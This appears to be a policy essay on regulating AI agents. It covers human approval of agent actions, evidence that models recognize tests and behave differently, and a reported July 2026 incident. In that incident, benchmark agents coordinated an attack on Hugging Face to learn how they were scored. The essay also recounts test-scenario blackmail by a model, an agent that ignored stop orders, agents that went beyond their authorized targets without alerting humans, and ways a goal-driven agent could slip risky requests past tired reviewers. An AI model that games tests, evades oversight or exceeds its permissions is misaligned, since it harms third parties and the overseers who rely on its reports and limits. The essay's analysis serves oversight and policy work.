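If the laboratory's manager had to approve each action, she would see every order before any money was spent and would probably catch the centrifuge, but she could easily miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's restriction. The second $600 order for gloves is a milder case of the same problem.

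If the manager approved a plan instead, she would see the steps together and could object to splitting the order before the agent had bought anything. But she would not review anything the plan left out. For example, an agent with approval to buy gloves from the usual supplier has to improvise when that supplier cancels. A law based on plans would therefore have to specify which departures need new approval.

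The laboratory's $1,000 threshold is an example of approval for exceptions only. Its weakness is that anything the rule wrongly treats as routine goes ahead without a person seeing it. A single approval can also cover later actions that nobody reviews. In Tencent's coding agent, which IMDA presents as a case study, approval to edit files lasts for a session, and approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. Tencent partly makes up for this by having the agent ask again when a later command looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed that type of command.

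Under the fourth design, the agent works without approval while a person watches and can stop it. She cannot stop anything the agent finishes before she reacts, which includes nearly all payments and emails. The stop order also has to work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Both of her orders were text for the model to interpret, whereas disabling an agent's key does not depend on the model's interpretation.

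Any of the four could satisfy a law that required only "human oversight". China's three classes of decision also don't specify how closely anyone must review something before authorizing it.

### How often people say yes

Doubts about human oversight are older than AI agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors escape accountability. He wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works.

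Some evidence for such doubts comes from experiments on automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

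Coding agents now provide data on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, while its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 93 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 requests if only three were bad. The low rejection rate that Singapore treats as a warning sign could likewise mean that the agent makes few bad requests. Testing whether reviewers notice danger requires showing them requests they should refuse.

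Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which the company was about to make the default reviewer for most users, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

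The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was testing its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. But to match the classifier, real users would have to stop more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers did.

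People seem to review an agent's plans more carefully than its individual requests. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval and 3 percent of individual requests. Some users surely reject a plan because they prefer another method, not because they think it is dangerous, so the gap overstates how much safer plan approval is.

Many users stop approving actions altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests bypassed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

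Growing trust may explain some of this, but the software practitioners covered in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. If a product widens an agent's permissions because its user keeps saying yes, it may be relying on approvals that reflect exhaustion rather than consent.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links these habits to reported problems with agents and files. Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how often problems occur, because people rarely file one when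 nothing goes wrong.

Anthropic is more hopeful about experienced users because they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. It infers that they have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. Anthropic argues that a law requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The tester experiment supports that advice, but the case for monitoring is weaker. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Most of this is ordinary collaboration rather than people catching something dangerous. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also found that developers who watch an agent and interrupt it review its approval requests less closely, and that only 20 percent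 of developers logged or audited what agents did. Anthropic acknowledges that software is also easier to check afterward than most work. A developer can test code before releasing it, but the laboratory can't test a purchase in the same way.

### Tests of better approval requests

Human approval restrains an agent better when the request is presented well. Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on requests that broke a restriction the user had stated. Each volunteer saw the requests in one of four displays.

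| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the second order of gloves, the last display might show that this purchase and the one a minute earlier total $1,200. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Rearranging the facts may have helped further, but the estimated effect ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers with the log did as badly as those with the rearranged facts, and each group approved 7 of 30.

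Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and the conditions were favorable because half the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw only one unsafe request among many harmless ones. People generally get worse at spotting a threat when it is rare, so results at work are likely to be closer to Anthropic's.

The usual remedy for fatigue is to ask less often, and Yan tested a version of this on 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second left the review to a model, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

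The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but the share of overreaching actions stopped was 20 percentage points lower than with approval of each action and 14.5 points lower than with the model. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

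Receiving fewer requests did not make people more careful. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the dangerous actions, but the three designs differed in too many ways for the study to identify the cause. People who could forbid something in advance mostly put off the decision. That finding is more useful to a legislator because it gives a reason to write some prohibitions into the default settings.

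### The reviewer as the person to blame

If approval catches so little, its main effect may be to decide who takes the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person who has little real control over a technology but takes the blame when it fails. Blaming that person protects the technology and its makers. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver had a show streaming on her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. On a smaller scale, a laboratory manager who approves a bad order at the end of a long afternoon could be blamed in a similar way, since the log will show that she approved it.

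California's law bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it would not fully protect the reviewer, because a defendant may still argue that other people share the fault. A legislature could close this gap by adopting Green's demand for evidence and barring a company from using a reviewer's approval in its defense unless it has shown that its reviewers catch most planted test requests. Airports already test their security staff by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans.

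Those who want to keep approval requirements usually propose fewer and weightier checkpoints. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public programming interface are irreversible, so limiting approval to those would mean asking about roughly one action in 125. Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of requests may not help much by itself, but Yan's participants still had about 11 requests in one simulated day. A manager who gets one request a week, with the full history and a box for her reasons, is in a very different position, although none of these studies tested exactly that.

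Training reviewers has a mixed record. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice from an automated aid, but no better at noticing events the aid failed to report. Training may therefore help the manager refuse a bad order that reaches her, but not notice one that the agent never sends her. In the same study, pairs did no better than individuals. This raises some doubt about the EU's two-person check for biometric matches, though the EU requires the two people to verify the match separately.

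The remaining reply is to have software enforce the limit. For riskier actions, IMDA recommends blocking a forbidden tool outright instead of telling the agent not to use it. Hossain and colleagues also tested letting the monitoring program behind their display block actions by itself. For one agent, this cut the share of unsafe effects that actually happened from 43.3 percent to 5.0 percent. Automatic blocking avoids reviewer fatigue, and with no reviewer to blame, responsibility stays with whoever set the limit. Somebody still has to decide the hard cases, but there should be far fewer of them.

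### What changes if the agent has goals

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager to help, make an honest mistake, be hijacked by someone who plants instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. The company wrote that it tests for agents pursuing their own goals but was not seeing this in practice. Its remedy in all four cases is to block the action. This supports the idea that an approval rule can work without settling whether the agent has goals, provided that the reviewer recognizes the action as dangerous.

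Most of the failures described above happen in all four cases. A tired manager will approve a centrifuge whether the agent wants one or has misread the inventory. Approval also fails either way when a prompt hides an action's effect, harm is spread over several steps, a stop order comes too late or users have switched approval off. Most of Anthropic's testers approved an altered line of text, with no dangerous agent involved. So even someone who thinks talk of machine goals is nonsense has enough reason not to rely on approval alone.

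An agent whose goals conflicted with its reviewer's could exploit each of these failures and make it worse. It could save a risky request for late in the session, when reviewers catch the least, or bury it among harmless ones. It could describe its actions misleadingly or split them into steps that look innocent. It could also stop asking for help. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic considers these pauses an important kind of oversight. An agent with conflicting goals would probably drop this safeguard first, because it depends entirely on the agent's cooperation.

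An agent can evade human approval without having goals in the realist's sense. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route after someone denies a request. One problem that Nannini and colleagues list for providers under Article 14 is that reinforcement learning may produce agents that evade oversight. A deflationist has no reason to dismiss this risk. If training rewards completed purchases and approvals slow purchases down, training will reinforce habits that avoid approvals. Deflationists and realists may disagree about how inventive such an agent would be, but both should expect it to try a second seller after the manager refuses the first.

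A drafter can guard against some of this without settling the disagreement. The law could require an independent recorder, rather than the agent, to describe the action, as in the system that Hossain and colleagues built. It could make an approval valid only for the exact action the reviewer saw, and treat a refusal as covering later attempts to get the same result by another route. These rules help a tired reviewer and give a manipulative agent fewer opportunities to manipulate the review.

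Replacing the human reviewer with a model is harder to agree on. By Anthropic's figures, the model is a much better reviewer than the human. But a goal realist may worry that an agent and a reviewer from the same company share blind spots or, at worst, goals. The commands in the tester experiment were clearly dangerous, and no agent had chosen them to get past the classifier. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with examples built to find its weaknesses, the classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. A legislator who expects agents to search for such weaknesses themselves has a reason to keep a person at the few most important checkpoints, even if that person rarely catches anything the model missed.

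## Can rules rely on observed behavior if a system may act differently when tested?

Anthropic's comparison of human and automated reviewers was a test, and a regulator would also need tests to issue an autonomy certificate or estimate how often an agent lies. Rules that define terms by behavior depend heavily on such tests because they don't cover what goes on inside a system. The most serious objection to these rules is that a system may behave well during a test and differently afterward. Cohen and colleagues gave this as a reason to ban the most capable long-term planning agents instead of testing them.

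### The objection in steps

Suppose an inspector tests whether the laboratory's purchasing agent lies to suppliers, sees no lies, and certifies it as honest. The objection to her certificate has four premises:

1. The certificate is sound only if the agent's behavior in tests predicts its behavior in use.
2. The agent can often tell a test from ordinary use.
3. When it can tell, it behaves differently.
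4. The inspector cannot measure the difference well enough to correct for it.

If all four are true, the certificate is unsound.

Views about goals bear mainly on the third premise. Goal realists have a general reason to expect it to hold, because an agent has a reason to pass a test if failing would set back its goals. They would also expect behavior in tests to differ most from behavior in ordinary use on whatever the inspector cares about most. Deflationists would expect differences only where training happened to produce them, and these could make a system look better or worse than it is. Researchers can measure the ability described in the second premise without a theory of goals.

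A clean test result is much weaker evidence if the agent can recognize tests. In the earlier example, 300 test negotiations without a lie suggested a lying rate below 1 percent. But if the agent recognizes 90 percent of the tests and never lies in those, while lying in 10 percent of the negotiations it takes to be real, its chance of lying in any one test is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. The inspector then still has a 5 percent chance of seeing no lies in 300 tests, so the same clean result rules out only a rate above about 10 percent in real use. If the agent recognized every test, she would learn nothing about its real negotiations, however many tests she ran.

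### How well models recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. It used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether a conversation came from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may well be better at recognizing tests.

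These scores measure what a model can do when asked. Other evidence shows that models sometimes think about tests unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, but they may still recognize them.

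Recognizing a test also seems to change a model's behavior. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. Anthropic had the model first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The runs were grouped by the model's own conclusions, so some other difference between the groups may explain part of the gap. Other researchers have avoided this problem by strengthening or suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. Li and colleagues cite several such experiments, in which doing so changed behavior relevant to safety.

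### Habit or strategy?

A deflationist can explain all this as learned association. Models train on a lot of exam-like text, and graders reward careful answers to it. A model may therefore become more careful when a prompt looks like a test, much as people lower their voices in a library without planning to. A realist would say the model represents that it is being tested and behaves well because one of its goals depends on passing.

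Some of Li and colleagues' results favor the first reading. The models' judgments depended partly on which model had written the replies in a transcript, mainly because of its style. They also depended on the wording of the question. GPT-5.4 classified certain coding and professional tasks as tests at most 5 percent of the time when asked about the motivation behind them, but at least 89 percent of the time when asked about their origin. That doesn't look much like a single settled belief, although the two questions differ slightly in meaning.

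*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes to examine six models and found that all of them internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. This result is expected whether a model acts differently under test because of a goal or out of habit, since a habit also needs something inside the model to trigger it.

A researcher could tell the readings apart by changing the consequences of a test without changing how it looks. She might give the purchasing agent the same obviously artificial negotiation twice, saying once that honest agents will keep their access to the payment account and once that they will lose it. A habit triggered by test-like text should produce honest answers both times, whereas an agent that was honest in order to keep its access should lie the second time. The agent might read the second message as a request to lie, so she would need to try several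 versions of it. She could also run a test that looks ordinary except that two unrelated suppliers share a bank account number. If the agent became more honest only after noticing this, it would be inferring that it was being tested and not just reacting to familiar wording, though a deflationist might still call that inference a sophisticated habit.

A system that acts differently when tested can mislead inspectors whether or not it has goals. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution until they were over. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which could be measured without deciding whether the software had goals.

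The interpretations suggest different remedies. If the system recognizes tests out of habit, the inspector can restore much of her test's value by making it look like ordinary work, for instance by building it from the laboratory's old orders. An agent with a strategy would look for any remaining differences between the test and ordinary work.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and each requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

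About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. The intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and they spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. One agent refused to take part because it was "malicious activity". Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."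 None of the agents alerted a human. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that the agents might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating.

Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
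| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

They conclude that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed. They had found the answers another way, but expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for it. The agents attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI didn't have.

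In its technical report, OpenAI describes the motive differently, as an attempt to find solutions online, and Hugging Face also thought the intruders wanted answers. But in both this account and the earlier one, the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended, and most of the agents in the table had both motives.

In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent, to read most of the material, and they did not closely check the classifications in the table. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions.

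The agents in this incident assumed they were in a test and behaved worse because of it, whereas the usual worry is that a system will behave better when it recognizes a test. A test of this kind may therefore overstate the danger of the finished product. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. This is reassuring about the product, but those experiments were also tests, so the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

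### Rules the agents' conduct would break

A permission rule is the easiest to apply. The instructions limited each agent to one weakness in one program, but the agents used other people's credentials to enter a company's servers. An auditor could establish the breach by comparing the instructions with the logs. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server".

An approval rule would also cover the attack if it required a person's consent before an agent entered any new outside system. If the rule accepted one approval for a whole experiment, OpenAI might have complied by approving the restart of its cybersecurity tests on July 7, even though nobody who gave that approval was thinking about Hugging Face.

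Limits based on an agent's level of autonomy are less certain to apply. Some of the agents ran for days without anyone approving their steps, which puts them at the highest of Feng and colleagues' five levels. But Feng and colleagues would allow that level for agents confined to a simulation, and OpenAI believed its agents were confined. A statute with this exception should make it depend on whether the confinement holds, not on whether the developer intended it to.

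In November, California sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which requires a finding about a machine's goals. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that the company misled the public about its precautions.

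No court has ruled on any of this yet. In a response quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI says that it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That defense doesn't depend on whether the agents had goals either.

### Where motive would matter

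Motive matters more for predicting whether something similar will happen again. OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that arose from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. Its figures provide some support for this. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the total (198 of 898) but 93 percent of those that agents discussed with one another. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have prevented much of the trouble.

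Relying on observed behavior might not prevent the next incident. OpenAI also found that cheating and attempts to get around technical limits had become more common while it trained the models, partly because such behavior sometimes earned a reward. A deflationist would infer that the models had picked up habits, which should weaken in situations that don't resemble a graded task. A realist might infer that they had acquired a lasting aim of getting high scores, which could lead an agent to interfere with anything that affects its score, including the people who assign it. If the purchasing agent's maker had trained it with rewards for low spending, the laboratory would want to know which inference was right.

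Later events are some evidence that the July incident was not a freak accident. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups suing five AI companies allege that other agents tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If these allegations are correct, fixing one benchmark will not be enough.

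METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask what "motives" drove the misbehavior and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder. A deflationist could accept this by taking "motive" to mean whatever change in conditions would have stopped the conduct. Researchers could rerun the test without impossible tasks, or tell the agents clearly that nobody would read the transcripts, and see which change mattered. Wijk and colleagues could not do this without access to the main model. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse.

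Motive also affects the choice of remedy. If the agents were mainly trying to get the answers, a court might order OpenAI to keep answers out of their reach. If they were mainly trying to defeat the scorer, that order would achieve little, and changes to training and grading would matter more. A court that cannot tell could order secure containment for all such tests, which would help in both cases. The fines are unlikely to do much by themselves. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total $400,000. The court could count the violations differently. The state is also asking for court orders and the surrender of profits, which could cost OpenAI far more.

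### Rules that depend less on tests

Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish each test's results with a measure of how easily models can recognize the test. A regulator could then give less weight to the tests that models easily recognize. This would help with the fourth premise, but it wouldn't show how a model behaves when it doesn't recognize a test. Four other kinds of rule rely less on tests of good behavior.

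Incident reporting uses evidence from events outside planned tests, so regulators don't have to infer from a test how a system will behave in use. But the evidence comes from the company with the most to lose. According to California's complaint, as Xinhua reports, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A count of incidents is also a poor measure of how often agents misbehave unless the company reports the number of runs. Eighty incidents would be alarming in a thousand runs, but in a hundred million they might mainly reflect careful monitoring by the company.

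Monitoring a system after its release could catch problems earlier. OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer, which it uses in its products but had not applied to these tests, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. But monitoring only helps if someone acts on the alerts. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an earlier run of ExploitGym, and staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert on July 5, the company fixed some flaws and resumed testing two days later. OpenAI says it next detected suspicious activity on July 19, about a week after the attack. A law on monitoring should therefore specify which alerts require a company to stop a system and who must confirm that it is safe to restart.

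Limits enforced outside the model, such as the laboratory's payment gateway, don't depend on whether an agent is honest, strategic or confused. But the barriers around OpenAI's agents were also outside the model, and the agents got through them. Researchers told Axios for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That is a reason to match barriers to an agent's abilities and to use several independent ones, as OpenAI now plans to do. An inspector can also test a barrier without relying on the agent to reveal how it would behave, by having people and other programs attack it, though the agent may be a better attacker than any she can find.

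The remaining option is to impose duties on any system with a dangerous ability, however well it behaves. A model that breaks into a secure server during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test. A failed attempt proves less, because a model may underperform on purpose or out of habit. Regulators can partly avoid this problem by also using a trigger that doesn't depend on performance, such as the amount of computation used in training. The drawback of ability-based duties is that a reliable system gets the same ones as an unreliable system with equal abilities, so the rule gives its developer no reason to make it better behaved.

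Testing AI models for dangerous abilities can be dangerous. In July, OpenAI switched off safeguards to find out how capable its models were. A law that requires such tests should also set conditions for running them, including outside checks of the containment before the first agent starts.

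## Does a shared definition settle how strict the rule should be?

A goal realist and a goal deflationist could agree on what an AI agent is and that a person must approve its riskier purchases, but they would still have to decide which purchases are risky enough to need approval.

So far they have what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a rule or a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of endangered species. Some people want to protect them out of a duty to nature, some to keep ecosystems stable, and some because an obscure species may yield a medicine, but all can support the same statute. Sunstein thinks such agreements help people with deep differences live together. Those on the losing side of a case "lose a decision, but not the world",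 because nobody has ruled against their whole outlook. Similarly, a deflationist can vote for an approval requirement without conceding that the laboratory's agent wants anything.

A shared definition of an AI agent settles which systems a regulator should consider, but not how strictly to treat them. People may similarly agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Sunstein notes that legislators have often been able to create large regulatory agencies only by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety". Other people then had to decide what those words meant in practice.

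Agreement on what a rule means also doesn't make the rule good. Sunstein points out that everyone could agree on the meaning of a rule banning anyone under twenty from working, and the rule would still be unjust and inefficient.

### The idea in AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. At the time, researchers seemed split over whether to emphasize near-term or long-term harms. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate on policies they both wanted, each for its own reasons. They think this approach suits problems where the underlying dispute is intractable and a policy is urgently needed. The dispute over machine goals seems to meet both conditions, since philosophers show no sign of settling it and companies are already selling agents.

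They also warn that the agreement may be brittle, may be only a stopgap, and may produce principles too vague to be useful. For example, everyone on the committee could endorse "appropriate human oversight" of purchasing agents, then disagree as soon as somebody proposed a dollar figure.

Later writers have questioned how Stix and Maas and others describe the two camps. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, considers the labels "near-term" and "long-term" misleading now that many experts expect the "long-term" events within years. He is objecting to the labels, and shorter timelines would make an agreement between the camps more urgent.

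A more serious problem is that cooperation may be superficial. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety and had a language model score how far each engaged with the other field. They classified 95.4 percent as disengaged. Another 72 papers showed what they call compartmentalized coexistence, in which each side acknowledges the other but avoids their differences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grant that this can help build coalitions but warn that it gives an appearance of unity and leaves problems that concern both fields unaddressed. A shared legal definition poses the same risk, because its supporters may expect very different rules to follow from it.

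*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) takes up another part of Sunstein's account, his emphasis on concrete cases. It proposes that people who disagree about principles for AI treat the decisions they do agree on as fixed points and reason from them by analogy. The committee might agree that the agent needs approval for a $9,000 centrifuge but not for a box of gloves, and then work through the cases in between.

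*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in 2025, is an example of such an agreement. It is a joint statement by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who think AI may transform the world within a decade, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect its effects to be gradual, like those of electricity. Both sides agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centers and nuclear weapons, and that nobody should rely on alignment, the training of AI to act on people's values, as the only line of defense. Their reasons differ. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will help manage AI, while the forecasters expect those controls to fail as systems become superhuman.

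Even this much agreement doesn't guarantee a law. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that they have yet to see concrete federal action on measures both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

### One definition and three rules

An illustration with invented figures shows how much a shared definition can leave open. Suppose the laboratory considers letting its agent order chemicals, and a harmful order would cost $50,000. Each order the agent handles saves $20 of staff time. Having a person review an order costs $4, and review catches 80 percent of harmful orders. Review pays for itself if the share of orders that are harmful is greater than:

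4 / (0.80 × 50,000) = 1 in 10,000

One regulator thinks of the agent as a somewhat careless clerk and estimates that 1 order in 100,000 is harmful. Review would then prevent an average loss of 40 cents per order at a cost of $4, so she waives it. A second regulator estimates the rate at 1 in 1,000, which means review would prevent an average loss of $40 per order, so he requires it.

Suppose the second regulator also comes to believe that the agent has goals of its own and would disguise its harmful orders, so that review would catch only 5 percent of them. The break-even rate is now:

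4 / (0.05 × 50,000) = 16 in 10,000

His own estimate is 10 in 10,000, so review is no longer worth its cost. He is more worried than before, but he has lost confidence in review. Each order carries an expected loss of $50 and saves only $20, so he would rather not let the agent order chemicals at all.

| Regulator's belief | Net value per order without review | With review | If the agent may not order |
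|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 harmful, 80% caught | $19.50 | $15.90 | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000 harmful, 80% caught | −$30.00 | $6.00 | $0 |
| 1 in 1,000 harmful, 5% caught | −$30.00 | −$31.50 | $0 |

All three rows use the same definitions of an AI agent, an order and an approval. The second regulator's belief about goals changed which rule he preferred, but it gave him no reason to change a definition.

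Neither regulator favors review, the middle option between free use and a ban. The first considers it a waste of money, and the second, once he expects disguise, considers it the worst of the three options. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt for a similar reason that compromise will work in AI policy. Some measures, such as transparency, help on any view, but others reduce one risk while increasing another. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which worries them more.

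Factors other than beliefs about goals also affect these numbers. If reviewers caught only 13.6 percent of harmful orders, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the break-even rate would be about 6 in 10,000 even if no orders were disguised. A deflationist might also expect disguised orders if training had rewarded the agent for getting approvals. The dispute over goals affects the calculation only to the extent that it changes someone's estimates.

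Experience could settle part of the disagreement. If 1 order in 1,000 were harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful orders in 3,000 would be only about 5 percent, so a clean record of that length should move the second regulator's original estimate toward the first's. It would reassure him less once he expected harmful orders to be disguised, because some might have passed as ordinary ones. This is consistent with *Why They Disagree* (2025), which found in hundreds of expert conversations about AI risk that opposing sides rarely disagree about current facts.

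Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the estimates themselves, at least for catastrophic risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that such figures may be only guesses. A policymaker who acts on a forecaster's odds has to explain them, unlike someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby. The objection is weaker for routine purchases, since a regulator can count mistakes. It is strong against the 5 percent figure for disguised orders, because nobody has records to support it. Even then, the calculation helps work out what someone would have to believe to prefer one rule over another.

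### Where to set the threshold

Real proposals about AI development differ just as widely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals, but nobody can reliably give them specific goals. They fear that a superintelligent system could cause human extinction, perhaps as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't take people into account. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative. They think an AI system that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anybody trusted it with major ones.

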